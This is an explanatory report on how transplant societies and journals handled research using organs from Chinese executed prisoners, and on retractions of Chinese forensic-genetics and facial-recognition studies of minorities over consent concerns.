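A much more serious allegation concerns prisoners of conscience, people the state has detained for their beliefs but not sentenced to death. In July 2006 two Canadians, the human rights lawyer David Matas and the former politician David Kilgour, reported that surgeons had killed many practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement persecuted in China, by removing their organs. They worked from outside China, using interviews and written material. Later reports made similar claims about Uyghurs. The Chinese government denies all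 these claims. TTS found the 2006 report alarming but could not investigate it, and asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to get the United Nations to do so.

The case for an embargo never depended on settling this dispute, because the practice that China admitted already broke the rules on consent.

### The first refusals

By 2006, Chinese transplant programmes were increasingly inviting foreign surgeons to work with them, and TTS members wanted to know which invitations they could accept. The society's ethics committee answered in a list of common questions. Doctors who obtained or transplanted organs from executed prisoners could not become members or present results from such transplants at TTS meetings, and TTS members were not to collaborate on studies of these transplants. The committee also said that members should accept Chinese trainees only if the trainees agreed to follow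 the society's standards for the rest of their careers.

TTS deliberately allowed some exchange with China. Chinese doctors could attend its meetings, and members could lecture in China if the visit encouraged reform. After long discussion, the committee also decided that international registries should accept records of patients who had received prisoners' organs, as long as the records stated the source of the organs and were kept out of registry studies. The committee wanted to know how many such transplants there were, which a complete ban would have hidden.

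In January 2012 the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* announced that it would no longer consider papers on human organ transplantation in China unless the authors attested that no organ came from an executed prisoner. Caplan, Rockman and Turka wrote in *Editorial position on publishing articles on human organ transplantation* that the same rule would apply to any other country that killed prisoners for their organs. They didn't want to punish Chinese doctors who abhorred the practice, and they doubted that a journal boycott would end it. They hoped mainly to draw attention to it.

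These rules relied heavily on the word of the people they were meant to restrain. Trainees could promise anything about their later careers, and authors could sign attestations that editors abroad had no way to check.

### What the journals published anyway

*Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (Rogers, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) is the best test of whether journals enforced these standards. The researchers searched the databases Medline, Scopus and Embase for papers published between January 2000 and April 2017. They kept papers from peer-reviewed English-language journals that reported outcomes for people who had received a heart, liver or lung in mainland China. This left 445 papers, covering 85,477 transplants.

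| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an ethics committee | 324 | 73% |
| Whether the organs came from executed prisoners | 33 | 7.5% |
| Consent of the organ donors | 6 | about 1% |

The gap between the first row and the last suggests that ethics committees were approving research on recipients without much attention to donors. A paper's failure to state the source doesn't prove that a particular organ came from a prisoner, but there was hardly any other source for transplants before 2010. Nineteen of the papers claimed that no prisoners' organs were used in 2,688 transplants that took place before China had a volunteer donor programme.

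Well-known journals published some of the papers. In *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China*, published in The Conversation, Rogers and Robertson reported that *Transplantation Proceedings* had published 65 and *PLOS ONE* 20. The *American Journal of Transplantation* and *Transplantation*, the official journal of TTS, had also published some, although both explicitly prohibited research on organs from prisoners.

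The totals combine papers from before and after the main policies, so they don't show whether compliance improved. They also leave out papers on kidney transplants, the most common kind, so the full number of doubtful papers is probably much larger. Rogers and Robertson disclosed ties to the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China (ETAC), a campaign group whose advisory committee Rogers chaired. Those ties are a reason to check their conclusions, but anyone can repeat the count from the published papers.

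### Ten percent retracted

Rogers and colleagues asked journals to retract all the papers until someone had investigated each one. Rogers had already challenged a study that *Liver International* decided to retract in 2017. It reported 564 liver transplants at one hospital, and its authors said the donors were volunteers. Rogers argued that, at the American rate of about 30 usable livers per 100 donors of that type, the hospital would have needed 1,880 donors. China had reported only 2,326 voluntary donations between 2011 and 2014, according to Quartz's *A Chinese medical study is being retracted*.

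The argument depends heavily on the American rate. Chinese officials later reported 2,342 livers from 3,116 voluntary donors in those four years, or about 75 per 100 donors. At that rate the hospital would have needed about 750 donors, still roughly a quarter of all voluntary donors in China.

Most editors avoided this kind of investigation and asked the authors for documents. *PLOS ONE* did this with a study of cancers in liver recipients. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2019), the authors said that all organs came from volunteers but supplied neither consent forms nor ethics approval, and did not clarify whether any organs had come from prisoners. The journal retracted the paper on these grounds, without having to prove where any organ came from. Another notice, *RETRACTION*, concerns transplants performed between 2002 and 2007, before a voluntary programme existed. The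 study's authors did not answer the publisher's questions, and the editors also found duplicated data in the graphs.

*PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* soon retracted 19 papers between them, according to The Medical Republic's *Research retracted following suspected organ harvesting*. An early count in Retraction Watch's *Journals have retracted or flagged more than 40 papers from China* came to 30 retractions and 13 expressions of concern. All of these except two retractions came after the 2019 review.

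Progress then slowed, and by October 2025 journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, about a tenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 papers still carried expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020. Thirteen of the retractions came in 2025 and cited the review, so a few editors are evidently still working through the list.

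Refusals by English-language journals also had a limited effect, because a surgeon who could not publish abroad could still publish in China. *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China* examined 11 journals and found that none had a policy of excluding data from unethical organ donation, although nine of them were indexed in MEDLINE.

### Surgeons' own accounts of removing hearts

Papers published in Chinese later became evidence against the surgeons who wrote them. In *Execution by organ procurement* (2022), Matthew Robertson, a researcher and former Chinese interpreter, and Jacob Lavee, an Israeli heart transplant surgeon, searched such papers for signs that removing the heart was what killed the donor.

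Their test depends on how doctors establish brain death. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may not start removing vital organs until the donor is dead and has been formally declared dead. Transplanted hearts usually come from donors whose hearts are still beating, so these donors must be brain-dead. The diagnosis includes an apnoea test, which checks whether the patient can breathe without help. Doctors can do this test only on a patient who already has a breathing tube and is on a ventilator. If a surgical team inserted the tube after the supposed declaration of brain death, or as the first step of removing the organs, no valid apnoea test had taken place. Robertson and Lavee also counted cases in which the donor had only a face mask.

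They first read 683 papers in a pilot study and collected phrases that described such cases. They then took 2,838 papers on heart and lung transplants published since 1980 from Robertson's collection of 124,770 Chinese papers related to transplantation. A computer program searched these for passages that closely resembled the phrases and selected 310 papers, which they read themselves.

In 71 of these papers, published between 1980 and 2015, the description ruled out a valid finding of brain death. The papers came from 56 hospitals, 12 of them military, in 15 provinces and named 348 authors. In one paper, the donor's heart muscle was purple and its beat weak until the team inserted a breathing tube. The heart then turned red and beat strongly, and the surgeons removed it.

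This is strong evidence that many operations broke the dead donor rule, because the surgeons had no reason to invent details that incriminated them. It is less certain who the donors were. Hardly any of the papers identify them, and Robertson and Lavee infer that they were prisoners from official statements that there were few volunteers. One paper describes a "brain trauma patient", which could mean an accident victim or a prisoner shot in the head. The study cannot show whether any donors were prisoners of conscience, or how common the practice was, since most operations never appear in a paper. It also provides no evidence about operations after 2015.

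Robertson and Lavee suspect that the surgeons were writing for a small circle of colleagues and never expected anyone to compile their papers. The surgeons may now be more careful about what they publish.

### From the 1984 rules to the 2024 regulation

China's health ministry issued interim rules on transplantation in March 2006, a week after witnesses first made the allegations about Falun Gong. The government turned the rules into a formal regulation in 2007. A pilot programme for voluntary donation began in 2010. From September 2013, hospitals had to allocate all donated organs through a national computer system, the China Organ Transplant Response System (COTRS).

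Promises to stop using prisoners' organs came later and were not always kept. In November 2013 the heads of 38 large transplant centres pledged in writing to stop, but the practice continued. In March 2014 the leaders of TTS and a related group wrote an open letter to President Xi Jinping saying that the world scorned China for it. On 3 December 2014 Huang Jiefu, the former vice-minister of health who led the reform, announced that hospitals would use only voluntary donations from 1 January 2015.

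A few journalists noticed that death-row prisoners could still donate voluntarily, which *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* calls an "open back door". Huang seemed to confirm this in January 2015, when he told a Chinese newspaper that such prisoners were citizens too and deserved encouragement if they wanted to atone by donating. After these remarks drew criticism abroad, he told *The New York Times* that he had been speaking "philosophically" and that in practice the system could not accept prisoners.

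Chinese law still does not explicitly forbid organ donation by condemned prisoners, as the transplant system's own leaders acknowledge. Nashan, Wang and Huang (2026) set out the official case in *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China*. Haibo Wang directs COTRS, and the third author is Huang Jiefu. They compare China with the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, which also have the death penalty and, according to their table, also lack an explicit ban. They write that condemned prisoners keep their legal right to consent to donation.

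They argue that the rules nevertheless make it impossible to use an executed prisoner's organs. Organs can come only from people who die in intensive care, where a doctor has to certify the death, whereas coroners certify deaths at execution sites. Under a regulation in force since May 2024, nobody who removes or transplants an organ may determine that the donor has died. An ethics committee has to approve each removal by a two-thirds majority, and fewer than a quarter of its members may be transplant doctors.

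These are real safeguards if hospitals follow them. The 1984 regulation gives reason for doubt because it was still in place in 2019. In a talk published as ETAC's *Ostracism or engagement in combating unethical medical research*, Matas argued that by keeping it in place, the government was telling doctors that the later consent law meant little.

### Real donors and suspicious numbers

Some of the best evidence of genuine reform comes from critics Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, who found that a few large hospitals were clearly doing voluntary transplants. A hospital in Wuhan appointed a full-time transplant coordinator in 2014 and published the training programme. Its donors rose from 98 in 2013 to 176 in 2015. A television documentary followed a donation in Shanghai and interviewed the donor's family. In Jilin province, the Red Cross figures roughly matched the hospitals'.

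The national figures looked much less natural. Robertson and colleagues found that the annual number of deceased donors closely followed a simple formula:

donors ≈ 108 × (years since 2010)²

| Year | Reported donors | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 433 | 432 |
| 2013 | 849 | 972 |
| 2014 | 1,702 | 1,728 |
| 2015 | 2,766 | 2,700 |
| 2016 | 4,080 | 3,888 |
| 2017 | 5,146 | 5,292 |
| 2018 | 6,316 | 6,912 |
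| 2024 | 6,744 | 21,168 |

They had first fitted a more flexible curve to the figures up to 2016. On R-squared, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, the three series for donors, kidneys and livers scored between 0.9989 and 0.9995. None of 50 other countries scored above 0.987. But R-squared tends to be high for any series that rises steeply, and few of those countries were building a donation system almost from nothing, which weakens the comparison. The formula overestimated the number of donors in 2018 by about 600, and the 2024 total in Nashan and colleagues' article is less than a third of what the formula predicts. The early figures could be invented, or they could come from a system that grew quickly and then levelled off.

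The Red Cross data are harder to explain innocently. Robertson and colleagues archived the organisation's website each time it changed between 2014 and 2017. Between 10 and 20 March 2016 the running totals rose by 30 donors and 640 organs, or 21 organs per donor, which is medically impossible. On another occasion the cumulative number of transplants fell. Three such anomalies each brought the average number of organs per donor back to 2.75 after it had drifted away. Registered volunteers rose by exactly 25,000 in one day at the end of 2015. A typing error could account for one or two of these oddities, but not for the repeated return to the same ratio.

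Someone probably adjusted these figures, but that does not show where any unrecorded organs came from. Officials could have been recording prisoners as voluntary donors, as the researchers suspect, or inflating their results to meet targets. The manipulation means that foreign societies cannot use official totals to verify that the practice has stopped.

A criminal case is similarly ambiguous. In 2018 a man named Shi became suspicious about his mother's organ donation in Anhui province because the paperwork had no serial number or official stamp. He went to the national donation office in Beijing, which had no record of her. A doctor allegedly offered him 460,000 yuan to keep quiet, and he refused. Six medical workers eventually went to prison. Nashan and colleagues present this as proof of oversight. The case shows that the authorities will prosecute, but the investigation started because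 a son persisted, and relatives of an executed prisoner would have much less chance of getting an investigation.

### Engagement and isolation

TTS had always combined its refusals with contact, and after the 2015 announcement it put more weight on the contact. It invited Huang to give a special lecture at its congress in Hong Kong in August 2016. In July 2017, according to Chinese media, TTS, WHO and two other bodies sent Huang a letter calling the Chinese system "ethically proper". The China Medical Board, an American-endowed foundation, has given nearly $2 million towards the reforms since 2006, some of it to build COTRS.

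Supporters of engagement can point to that system and to the hospitals where it works. TTS and WHO had dealt directly with the vice-minister of health since 2006, and several measures he promised at the time later became law. Insiders also believe the change is real. According to Nashan and colleagues, Nancy Ascher and Francis Delmonico, who chaired the TTS ethics committee before Tibell, wrote in 2023 that China had ended unethical procurement in 2015.

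Robertson and colleagues object that the international bodies based their approval mostly on pre-arranged visits to a few hospitals and never tried to verify that prisoners' organs were no longer being used. The World Psychiatric Association had at least required the Soviet psychiatric society to accept a later inspection as a condition of readmission.

TTS used the embargo and the contacts at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. Robertson and colleagues themselves consider negative international attention a key reason for the reform. The dates suggest that journals played a small part, since officials admitted the practice before the TTS policy existed and the reform announcement came more than four years before most of the retractions. Public embarrassment seems to have mattered more. Huang's retreat in 2015 is the clearest example of an official responding to it, although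 what changed in that case was his explanation of the rules.

The critics of engagement wanted stricter refusals but disagreed about how strict. The American Public Health Association's *Building a Public Health Response to Organ Transplant Abuse in China* (2021) recommended tougher ethical conditions for collaboration. Rogers and Robertson proposed a moratorium on all clinical transplant papers from China until an international summit had agreed on rules. In *Why journals should stop publishing transplantation research from China* (2021), Sharif considered the allegations about prisoners of conscience credible and thought journals risked complicity.

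A conditional ban is fairer than a total ban because it lets the hospital in Wuhan publish its results and gives other hospitals a reason to keep proper records. The retractions of 2019 show that editors can demand documents when they want to. But a conditional ban works only if the documents are reliable, and 19 papers had described their organ sources as clean at a time when there were practically no volunteer donors. A total ban avoids this problem, but it treats all surgeons alike, so honest ones gain nothing from good practice until the whole country changes.

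### The heart and lung society's ban

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) chose the total ban in April 2022, after less sweeping statements in 2007 and 2014. Holm, Fedson and colleagues (2022), in *International society for heart and lung transplantation statement on transplant ethics*, wrote that China "stands alone" in systematically supporting the use of executed prisoners' organs. The society would therefore accept no transplant research involving organs or tissue from human donors in China for its meetings, journals or registry. This went further than the TTS policy, which had kept registries open so that outsiders could see what was happening.

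The ban did not cover all Chinese scientists. A cardiologist in Shanghai could still submit a study of mechanical heart pumps or animal transplants. The restriction on training, however, was close to absolute. Members were not to knowingly teach transplantation to visiting doctors without a guarantee that the doctors would never use the skill on prisoners' organs, and it is hard to see who could have given one.

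Holm and colleagues cited four sources for their claim about China. Two were Lavee's studies with Robertson, and Lavee was also an author of the statement. Their case was weakest on the continued use of prisoners after 2015, since the study of brain death ended in that year and the statistical study could not identify donors. They responded by putting the burden of proof on China. The society would review the ban every year "pending independently obtained proof" that the practice had ceased. This gave China a way to get the ban lifted, but the statement didn't specify who should collect the proof or what would count as enough.

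It is unclear whether the 2022 ban still stands. In July 2026 ISHLT (2026) published a new ethics statement and a framework for applying it, and its announcement mentions neither China nor the ban. The statement intentionally avoids "case-specific rules", according to the society's summary of the framework. Reviewers are to decide whether they have "sufficient confidence" that a submission fits the society's principles, and ISHLT (2026) stresses that accepting a submission does not certify the practices of any country or hospital. This sounds like a return to judging papers one by one. The ISHLT instructions for submitting abstracts to the 2027 meeting do not exclude any country or list a question about where organs came from.

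## Retracting papers without free consent: forensic genetics

Journals also had to decide what to do about Chinese papers in forensic genetics, which uses DNA to identify people or infer their ancestry or appearance for police and courts. Many of these papers described the DNA of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities, and many had police officers among their authors. Since 2019 Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has challenged more than a hundred papers, including some on facial recognition. Journals have retracted 40, mostly because consent and ethics documents were missing or inconsistent, but Chinese police went on collecting DNA.

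### How reference data help the police

A forensic DNA profile usually records short tandem repeats (STRs), places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that differs from person to person. When a profile from a crime scene matches a suspect's, the police need to know how likely it is that someone else would match by chance. They work this out from how common each variant is in the population. If a person has two different variants at one place, with frequencies p and q, the chance that an unrelated person has the same pair is:

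2 × p × q

With frequencies of 10% and 20%, the chance is 4%, or one in 25. Multiplying the chances across fifteen places with such pairs gives about one in a thousand billion billion.

The frequencies of genetic variants differ between ethnic groups and regions, so geneticists publish reference data for each. These data have legitimate uses in criminal cases and paternity tests. If a court used Han Chinese frequencies to assess a DNA match with a Uyghur suspect, a coincidental match could seem much less likely than it was.

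In a typical example, *Genetic analysis of 32 InDels in four ethnic minorities from Chinese Xinjiang* tested 32 DNA markers on Hui, Mongol, Uyghur and Kazakh people and found that they distinguished individuals better than a commercial kit in all four groups. The markers could also separate broad populations, such as East Asians and Europeans. Some police research targets particular ethnic groups. Munsterhjelm (2024), in *Crimes against Humanity in Xinjiang and the Crisis in Forensic Genetics*, writes that the Yale geneticist Kenneth Kidd shared 2,266 DNA samples with the forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. The institute used them in research and patents on inferring ancestry, with Uyghurs as a target.

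A father passes the STRs on his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so men in the same male line have nearly the same profile. Police can sample some of the men in an area and build family trees that cover many of the others, as The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* explains. The world's largest collection of these profiles, the Y-Chromosome Haplotype Reference Database, is at the Charité hospital in Berlin and had about 300,000 in 2021. The profiles carry no names, but police use them to estimate where a suspect's family comes from and then guess his ethnicity.

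To find a particular person, however, police need their own database of named people, which journals don't control. Published reference data only make that database more useful.

### Police officers as co-authors

Moreau told The Intercept that researchers often make someone a co-author in return for collecting samples, so a police officer's name on a paper suggests that police took some of the blood. He reviewed 529 forensic genetics papers from China published between 2011 and 2018 and found that as many as half involved the police or justice system, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. Of the papers with such links, 17% contained data on Tibetans and 22% on Uyghurs, though each group makes up less than 1% of China's population.

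These percentages probably exaggerate how far the researchers singled out minorities. A geneticist needs roughly the same number of samples to estimate frequencies in a small group as in a large one, so small groups will always look over-studied for their size. The police links matter more, because people may not have been able to refuse to give samples.

In Xinjiang many people had no such choice. Radio Free Asia reported in *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend* that Qelbinur Sidiq, who testified at the Uyghur Tribunal in 2021, said the authorities made her give blood, fingerprints and a retina scan in 2016. People who have been through this may well sign a consent form when a researcher arrives with a policeman, so even a genuine signature would not show that they had agreed freely.

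A police role in research can take years to come out, as one paper in *Scientific Reports* shows. In 2018 a team from China and Australia published a study of 1,842 people from four ethnic groups in Xinjiang. In an *Author Correction*, Zhan, Adnan and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that they had not obtained consent to publish the participants' genetic data, and the journal removed the data file but did not retract the paper. One of the authors, Dennis McNevin, told *Nature* that it was not unusual for police to help with such research. The editors retracted the paper in June 2024. According to the *Retraction Note* (2024), the authors had indicated that a police officer "may have been present" in the team collecting blood, and the editors thought this might have compromised people's freedom to refuse. McNevin and Adnan disagreed.

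### Eighteen papers in one medical journal

*Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* is a Wiley medical research journal. Forensic genetics is outside its stated scope, but in 2019 it began to publish forensic papers from China. Moreau found 18 suspect papers with an automated search that he runs from time to time. He told the editor that the journal had published only two forensic studies from outside China since its founding in 2013, according to The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* (2021). He suspected that authors had found they could publish studies of Tibetans and Muslim minorities there.

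In *Ethics in editorship*, Veltman (2025) describes what happened next. Joris Veltman, a geneticist, was on the journal's editorial board at the time. Moreau sent the first complaint to the editor-in-chief, Suzanne Hart, on 14 March 2021 and copied Veltman in. Moreau wanted the journal to go well beyond checking the consent forms and reassess the papers against the Declaration of Helsinki's standards for vulnerable groups and against general ethical principles, including avoiding harm.

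Hart replied the next day that she was looking into the matter, but months passed without a decision. On 14 June Moreau wrote to Wiley and the whole board. Several board members said they had not known that the journal had published the papers. Their positions were honorary, and scientists often sit on several boards at once. Hart explained that there had been a death in her family and that a message to Moreau had got stuck in her outbox. A few weeks later there was still no decision, and board members started to resign, with eight of the 25 leaving.

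Veltman decided to stay so that he could push for a proper investigation. On 7 July he wrote to Wiley's management, and its director of research integrity replied that one would begin immediately. In early August Wiley expected the investigation to continue into September, but it took until February 2024. Veltman and Moreau regularly asked for updates, but Wiley told them very little.

Wiley then retracted all 18 papers, in notices with almost identical wording. The *Retraction* of a study of Mongolians in Xinjiang states that a review found "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported", and that the documents were not detailed enough to resolve the concerns. The participants had also not agreed to public sharing of their data. The journal withdrew the data out of concern that someone could use them to identify people. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

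The notice does not mention the police or any harm to Mongolians as a group. Moreau had asked whether the journal should publish such research at all, but Wiley addressed only the paperwork.

At least eight of the 18 papers were about Han Chinese, the country's majority, although news reports generally described the papers as studies of minorities and Veltman calls them studies of vulnerable populations. The *Retraction* of a study in Shanghai and the *Retraction* of one in Jilin province give the same reasons as the notice on the Mongolians. Han donors may have had good reason to worry about where their DNA went, because Chinese police were collecting samples from men of all ethnic groups. But it would be wrong to count all 18 retractions as rulings on the persecution of minorities.

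It is also unclear how much the board's pressure on Wiley mattered. The resignations brought press coverage, and Veltman could question management as a board member, but neither produced a quick decision. Veltman still wanted to know who had handled the peer review and why the reviewers had found no problems. He resigned once the journal retracted the papers.

### The Berlin profiles and the Copenhagen paper

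In December 2021 *Human Genetics*, a Springer Nature journal, retracted a much larger study, which used DNA from nearly 38,000 men across China, including Tibetans and Uyghurs. At least nine of its authors worked for police departments or police academies. Moreau had first complained about it in June 2020. The editors cited doubts about informed consent, and three authors, including the two lead authors, agreed to the retraction.

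Lutz Roewer, one of those lead authors, oversees the Berlin database. The men's profiles were still in it when The Intercept reported the retraction, and anyone with an internet connection could query them. More than two dozen other papers had already used the study's findings. In February 2023, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*, an advisory board of the International Society for Forensic Genetics suggested that database curators decide case by case, discarding data where there was a high chance that researchers had not obtained consent. One drawback is that minorities would then be less represented in the databases.

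In November 2025, another journal, *Forensic Sciences Research*, retracted a study of 264 Uyghurs, even though the journal's owner, the Academy of Forensic Science, answers to China's Ministry of Justice. The three authors worked at the University of Copenhagen, and one, Halimureti Simayijiang, was also affiliated with Xinjiang Police College, which had partly funded the research. Oxford University Press began publishing the journal in 2023 and decided in 2025 to stop at the end of that year, according to Cherwell's *Oxford University Press ceases publication of Chinese-owned journal following ethical concerns* (2025).

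The authors stated that all the participants had given written consent. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch objected that, in such a coercive environment, it was "not really possible for Uyghurs to say no", as Cherwell reported. The journal's notice, *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025), gives a different reason for the retraction. The paper stated that Danish law on health research did not require ethical approval for the work, and the publisher could not establish whether this was true, even after consulting the university and the local ethics committee. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

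This was stricter than COPE's usual advice, which is to publish an expression of concern when the evidence is inconclusive. The journal had already published one in 2024. It then effectively required the authors to prove their exemption was valid. If other journals did the same, many more papers would probably fail.

### Forty retractions

By early 2024, journals had retracted 30 papers because of Yves Moreau's campaign, and at least 70 of the papers he had challenged had been under investigation for more than two years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. A biography on Moreau's website, written in 2025 or later, gives a total of 40 retractions. Journals have therefore retracted fewer than four in ten of the papers he challenged.

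That is still a much higher share than in transplant medicine, where journals retracted about a tenth of the papers in the 2019 review. But the comparison makes forensic genetics look better than it should, because one publisher made 18 of the retractions in a single decision. Moreau also told Retraction Watch that he thinks about 1,000 papers on Chinese populations need ethical reassessment. Journals have retracted about 4% of that number.

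Editors can retract papers more quickly. *PLOS ONE* retracted a 2022 study of Tibetans three months after Moreau complained. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* reports that *BMC Public Health* took four months to retract a study linked to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that dominates much of the region. Ed Gerstner, then director of journal policy at Springer Nature, told the South China Morning Post that other cases took longer because staff had to assess technical documents in Chinese and communicate with people at several organisations. Moreau has called the longest delays "editorial misconduct".

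Some publishers also changed their rules. Springer Nature strengthened its policies on vulnerable groups and started looking for suspect papers itself. MDPI, another large publisher, cleared all seven papers that Moreau had challenged in its journal *Genes*, but from mid-2021 it required extra scrutiny of studies of vulnerable groups.

### When the documents are in order

An editor can fairly easily defend a retraction over consent, because the editor only has to decide whether the authors can produce documents that support what they wrote about it. This does not require a judgment about what is happening in Xinjiang. The same test applies to a study of Han people in Shanghai, so authors cannot easily call it political.

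The test can also lead to the retraction of papers by senior scientists. In 2021 Springer Nature retracted four papers on the DNA of hundreds of Uyghurs because the authors could not prove that an ethics committee had approved the work. One of the authors was Li Caixia, the chief forensic scientist at the Ministry of Public Security.

A single enquiry is sometimes enough to get a paper retracted. *Frontiers in Genetics* contacted the ethics committee that had supposedly approved a study in Xinjiang, and the committee could not confirm that it had reviewed the study, according to the journal's *Retraction*. Another paper, in the *International Journal of Legal Medicine*, had three authors from the Karamay police force, which the US government sanctioned in 2019. Retraction Watch reported that the paper's corresponding author admitted the study had no ethics approval and asked for the retraction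 himself.

The rule's weakness is that police laboratories can supply the required documents. *Forensic Sciences Research* published a paper on DNA markers in five Chinese ethnic groups with a statement that the study had no human participants, although the authors described collecting blood. The journal pointed out the contradiction in an *Expression of Concern* (2024). After the authors sent in documents, the journal corrected the statement in June 2025 and did not retract the paper.

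According to *Correction to: Genetic Polymorphisms of 21 STR Loci* (2025), all participants gave informed consent, and the research was approved by the ethics committee of the Ministry of Justice's Academy of Forensic Science, which owns the journal. The documents may be entirely accurate, and the approval number suggests that the committee approved the research in 2014, before the authorities opened the re-education camps in Xinjiang. But a ministry's own committee is a poor judge of whether people can safely refuse the state, and the paperwork doesn't make the data any less useful to police.

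In November 2025, five months after this correction, the same journal retracted the Copenhagen paper. Both outcomes depended on whether the authors could document their ethical position, and it is hard to believe that this reflects the danger to the people studied.

The rule would also cause problems outside China if editors applied it consistently. Munsterhjelm argues that forensic geneticists accepted weak claims of consent long before the Xinjiang scandal. Researchers took samples from the Karitiana and Surui peoples of Brazil in 1987, and both peoples have repeatedly asked for research on their DNA to end. Kidd shared their samples, among others, with the Chinese police institute. The Berlin database has also come under scrutiny for including DNA from Roma, a persecuted minority in Europe. Veronika Lipphardt, a historian of science at the University of Freiburg, told The Intercept that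 police in democratic countries have collected data from marginalised groups in similar ways.

### Moreau's dispute with the publishers

Gerstner told the South China Morning Post that Springer Nature did not think it appropriate to boycott research from whole countries. He thought all research should be assessed on its own merits and its adherence to ethical standards, wherever it came from. Judging papers individually protects researchers who have done nothing wrong and gives authors a chance to answer specific charges. Nie Jing-Bao, a bioethicist from China who works in New Zealand, described the dilemma of Chinese scientists who try to do good research inside an authoritarian system and then get caught up in accusations.

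Moreau replies that an editor who checks papers one at a time, and only for consent, will miss the purpose of the research. He thinks the larger question is whether journals should publish studies of vulnerable minorities when the authorities persecuting them are involved. He told Retraction Watch that academic research on forensic population genetics was impossible in China. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Precious DNA* reports his view that journals should refuse papers wherever the collection of DNA or facial scans is part of a system of repression. Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* (2020) reported that other scholars were already arguing in January 2020 that checking consent did not go far enough.

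Moreau has a strong case where police officers are authors or collected the blood, because the problem does not depend on any one consent form. His position is weaker when it covers all DNA profiling studies of any Chinese population. A university team in Shanghai that recruits volunteers for a paternity study would then have no way to publish, however careful it was. Even so, this would be an academic embargo on only one kind of research, so Gerstner's objection to boycotting a country does not really answer it.

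The publishers also have commercial reasons for caution. The editor of *Annals of Human Genetics*, another Wiley journal, resigned in September 2020 after the company declined to publish a letter he had written with Moreau and others. The letter proposed a boycott of papers from China, and Wiley managers had said it could cause problems for the company's China office. Moreau later described the letter as a provocation meant to start a debate.

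As a compromise, the Uyghur Human Rights Project proposed a checklist of warning signs that would trigger a deeper review of a paper. Editors could still judge each paper separately, but they would have to consider the setting of the research before publication. A police college's grant or a sanctioned co-author would trigger the review even if the consent form was perfect. Someone would still have to be willing to reject a well-documented paper.

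### Kuwait, Thermo Fisher and the Chinese police

Moreau's clearest success with a government came before his campaign against journals. In 2015 Kuwait announced plans to require DNA samples from all citizens, residents and visitors. Moreau helped lead an international campaign against the law and asked the European Society of Human Genetics to speak out. Kuwait abandoned the law in 2016, according to The Intercept, or in 2017, according to the South China Morning Post.

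Pesquisa FAPESP attributes the change to the bad publicity, which is plausible. Kuwait had announced the plan openly and had not yet built a system around it. The law also covered everyone in the country, including influential people and foreigners whose governments might complain, while Uyghur villagers have no such allies. The campaign did not rely on retractions, so it is evidence that public criticism by scientists can work, but it is little evidence of what journals can achieve.

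Equipment suppliers can withhold machines and chemicals that police laboratories have to keep buying. The American company Thermo Fisher halted sales of its DNA identification products in Xinjiang in 2019 and in Tibet at the end of 2023. Munsterhjelm argues that if the field had had a meaningful ethical system, its suppliers would have stopped in 2017 or 2018, when evidence of mass detention was already overwhelming. Both halts were also regional, so the company could still sell in the rest of China.

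Chinese police continued to collect DNA after the first retractions. In December 2021 Emile Dirks, a researcher at the University of Toronto, described a "nationwide, multiyear campaign" that targeted people who were neither suspects nor known relatives of suspects. By then the authorities had taken DNA from nearly all residents of Xinjiang and Tibet, according to The Intercept. Any slowdown there since then would therefore be hard to credit to journals.

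## Retracting papers and withdrawing datasets: facial recognition

The dispute over consent that led journals to retract studies of Uyghur DNA extended to studies of Uyghur faces. The best-known case is a 2018 paper on telling Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students apart in photographs. Wiley, its publisher, attached a warning to the paper but had not retracted it as of March 2024. Researchers in this field can also withdraw a dataset, a collection of images that others use to train and test software. The creators of two influential datasets did this in 2019, but other researchers kept using copies for years.

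### How software sorts faces by ethnic group

To build ethnicity recognition software, developers collect photographs of faces and label each with the person's ethnic group. They train a classifier, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as often as possible, and test it on new photographs. Once police connect the classifier to a camera, it scores each passing face for each group. The system can send an alert when the score for one group is high enough.

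Ordinary face recognition compares a face with stored pictures of named people. Ethnicity recognition doesn't need those pictures, so police can use it to single out a person for being Uyghur without knowing who they are.

Chinese companies have offered police facial recognition software that identifies Uyghurs. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* lists "Uyghur alarms" from Huawei and Megvii, "real-time Uyghur warnings" from Dahua and a Hikvision camera that detected Uyghurs. IPVM, an American organisation that reports on video surveillance, says that Chinese police use the technology widely. It found no equivalent products for Tibetans or Koreans. In 2019 Coda Story reported that most of China's billion-dollar facial recognition start-ups sold ethnicity software to police. One firm, DeepGlint, advertised it while sponsoring a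 competition at Imperial College London, and the organisers later dropped the sponsorship. These reports are better evidence of what companies sold than of what police did after an alert. China denies mistreating anyone in Xinjiang.

### The 2018 paper and Wiley's defence

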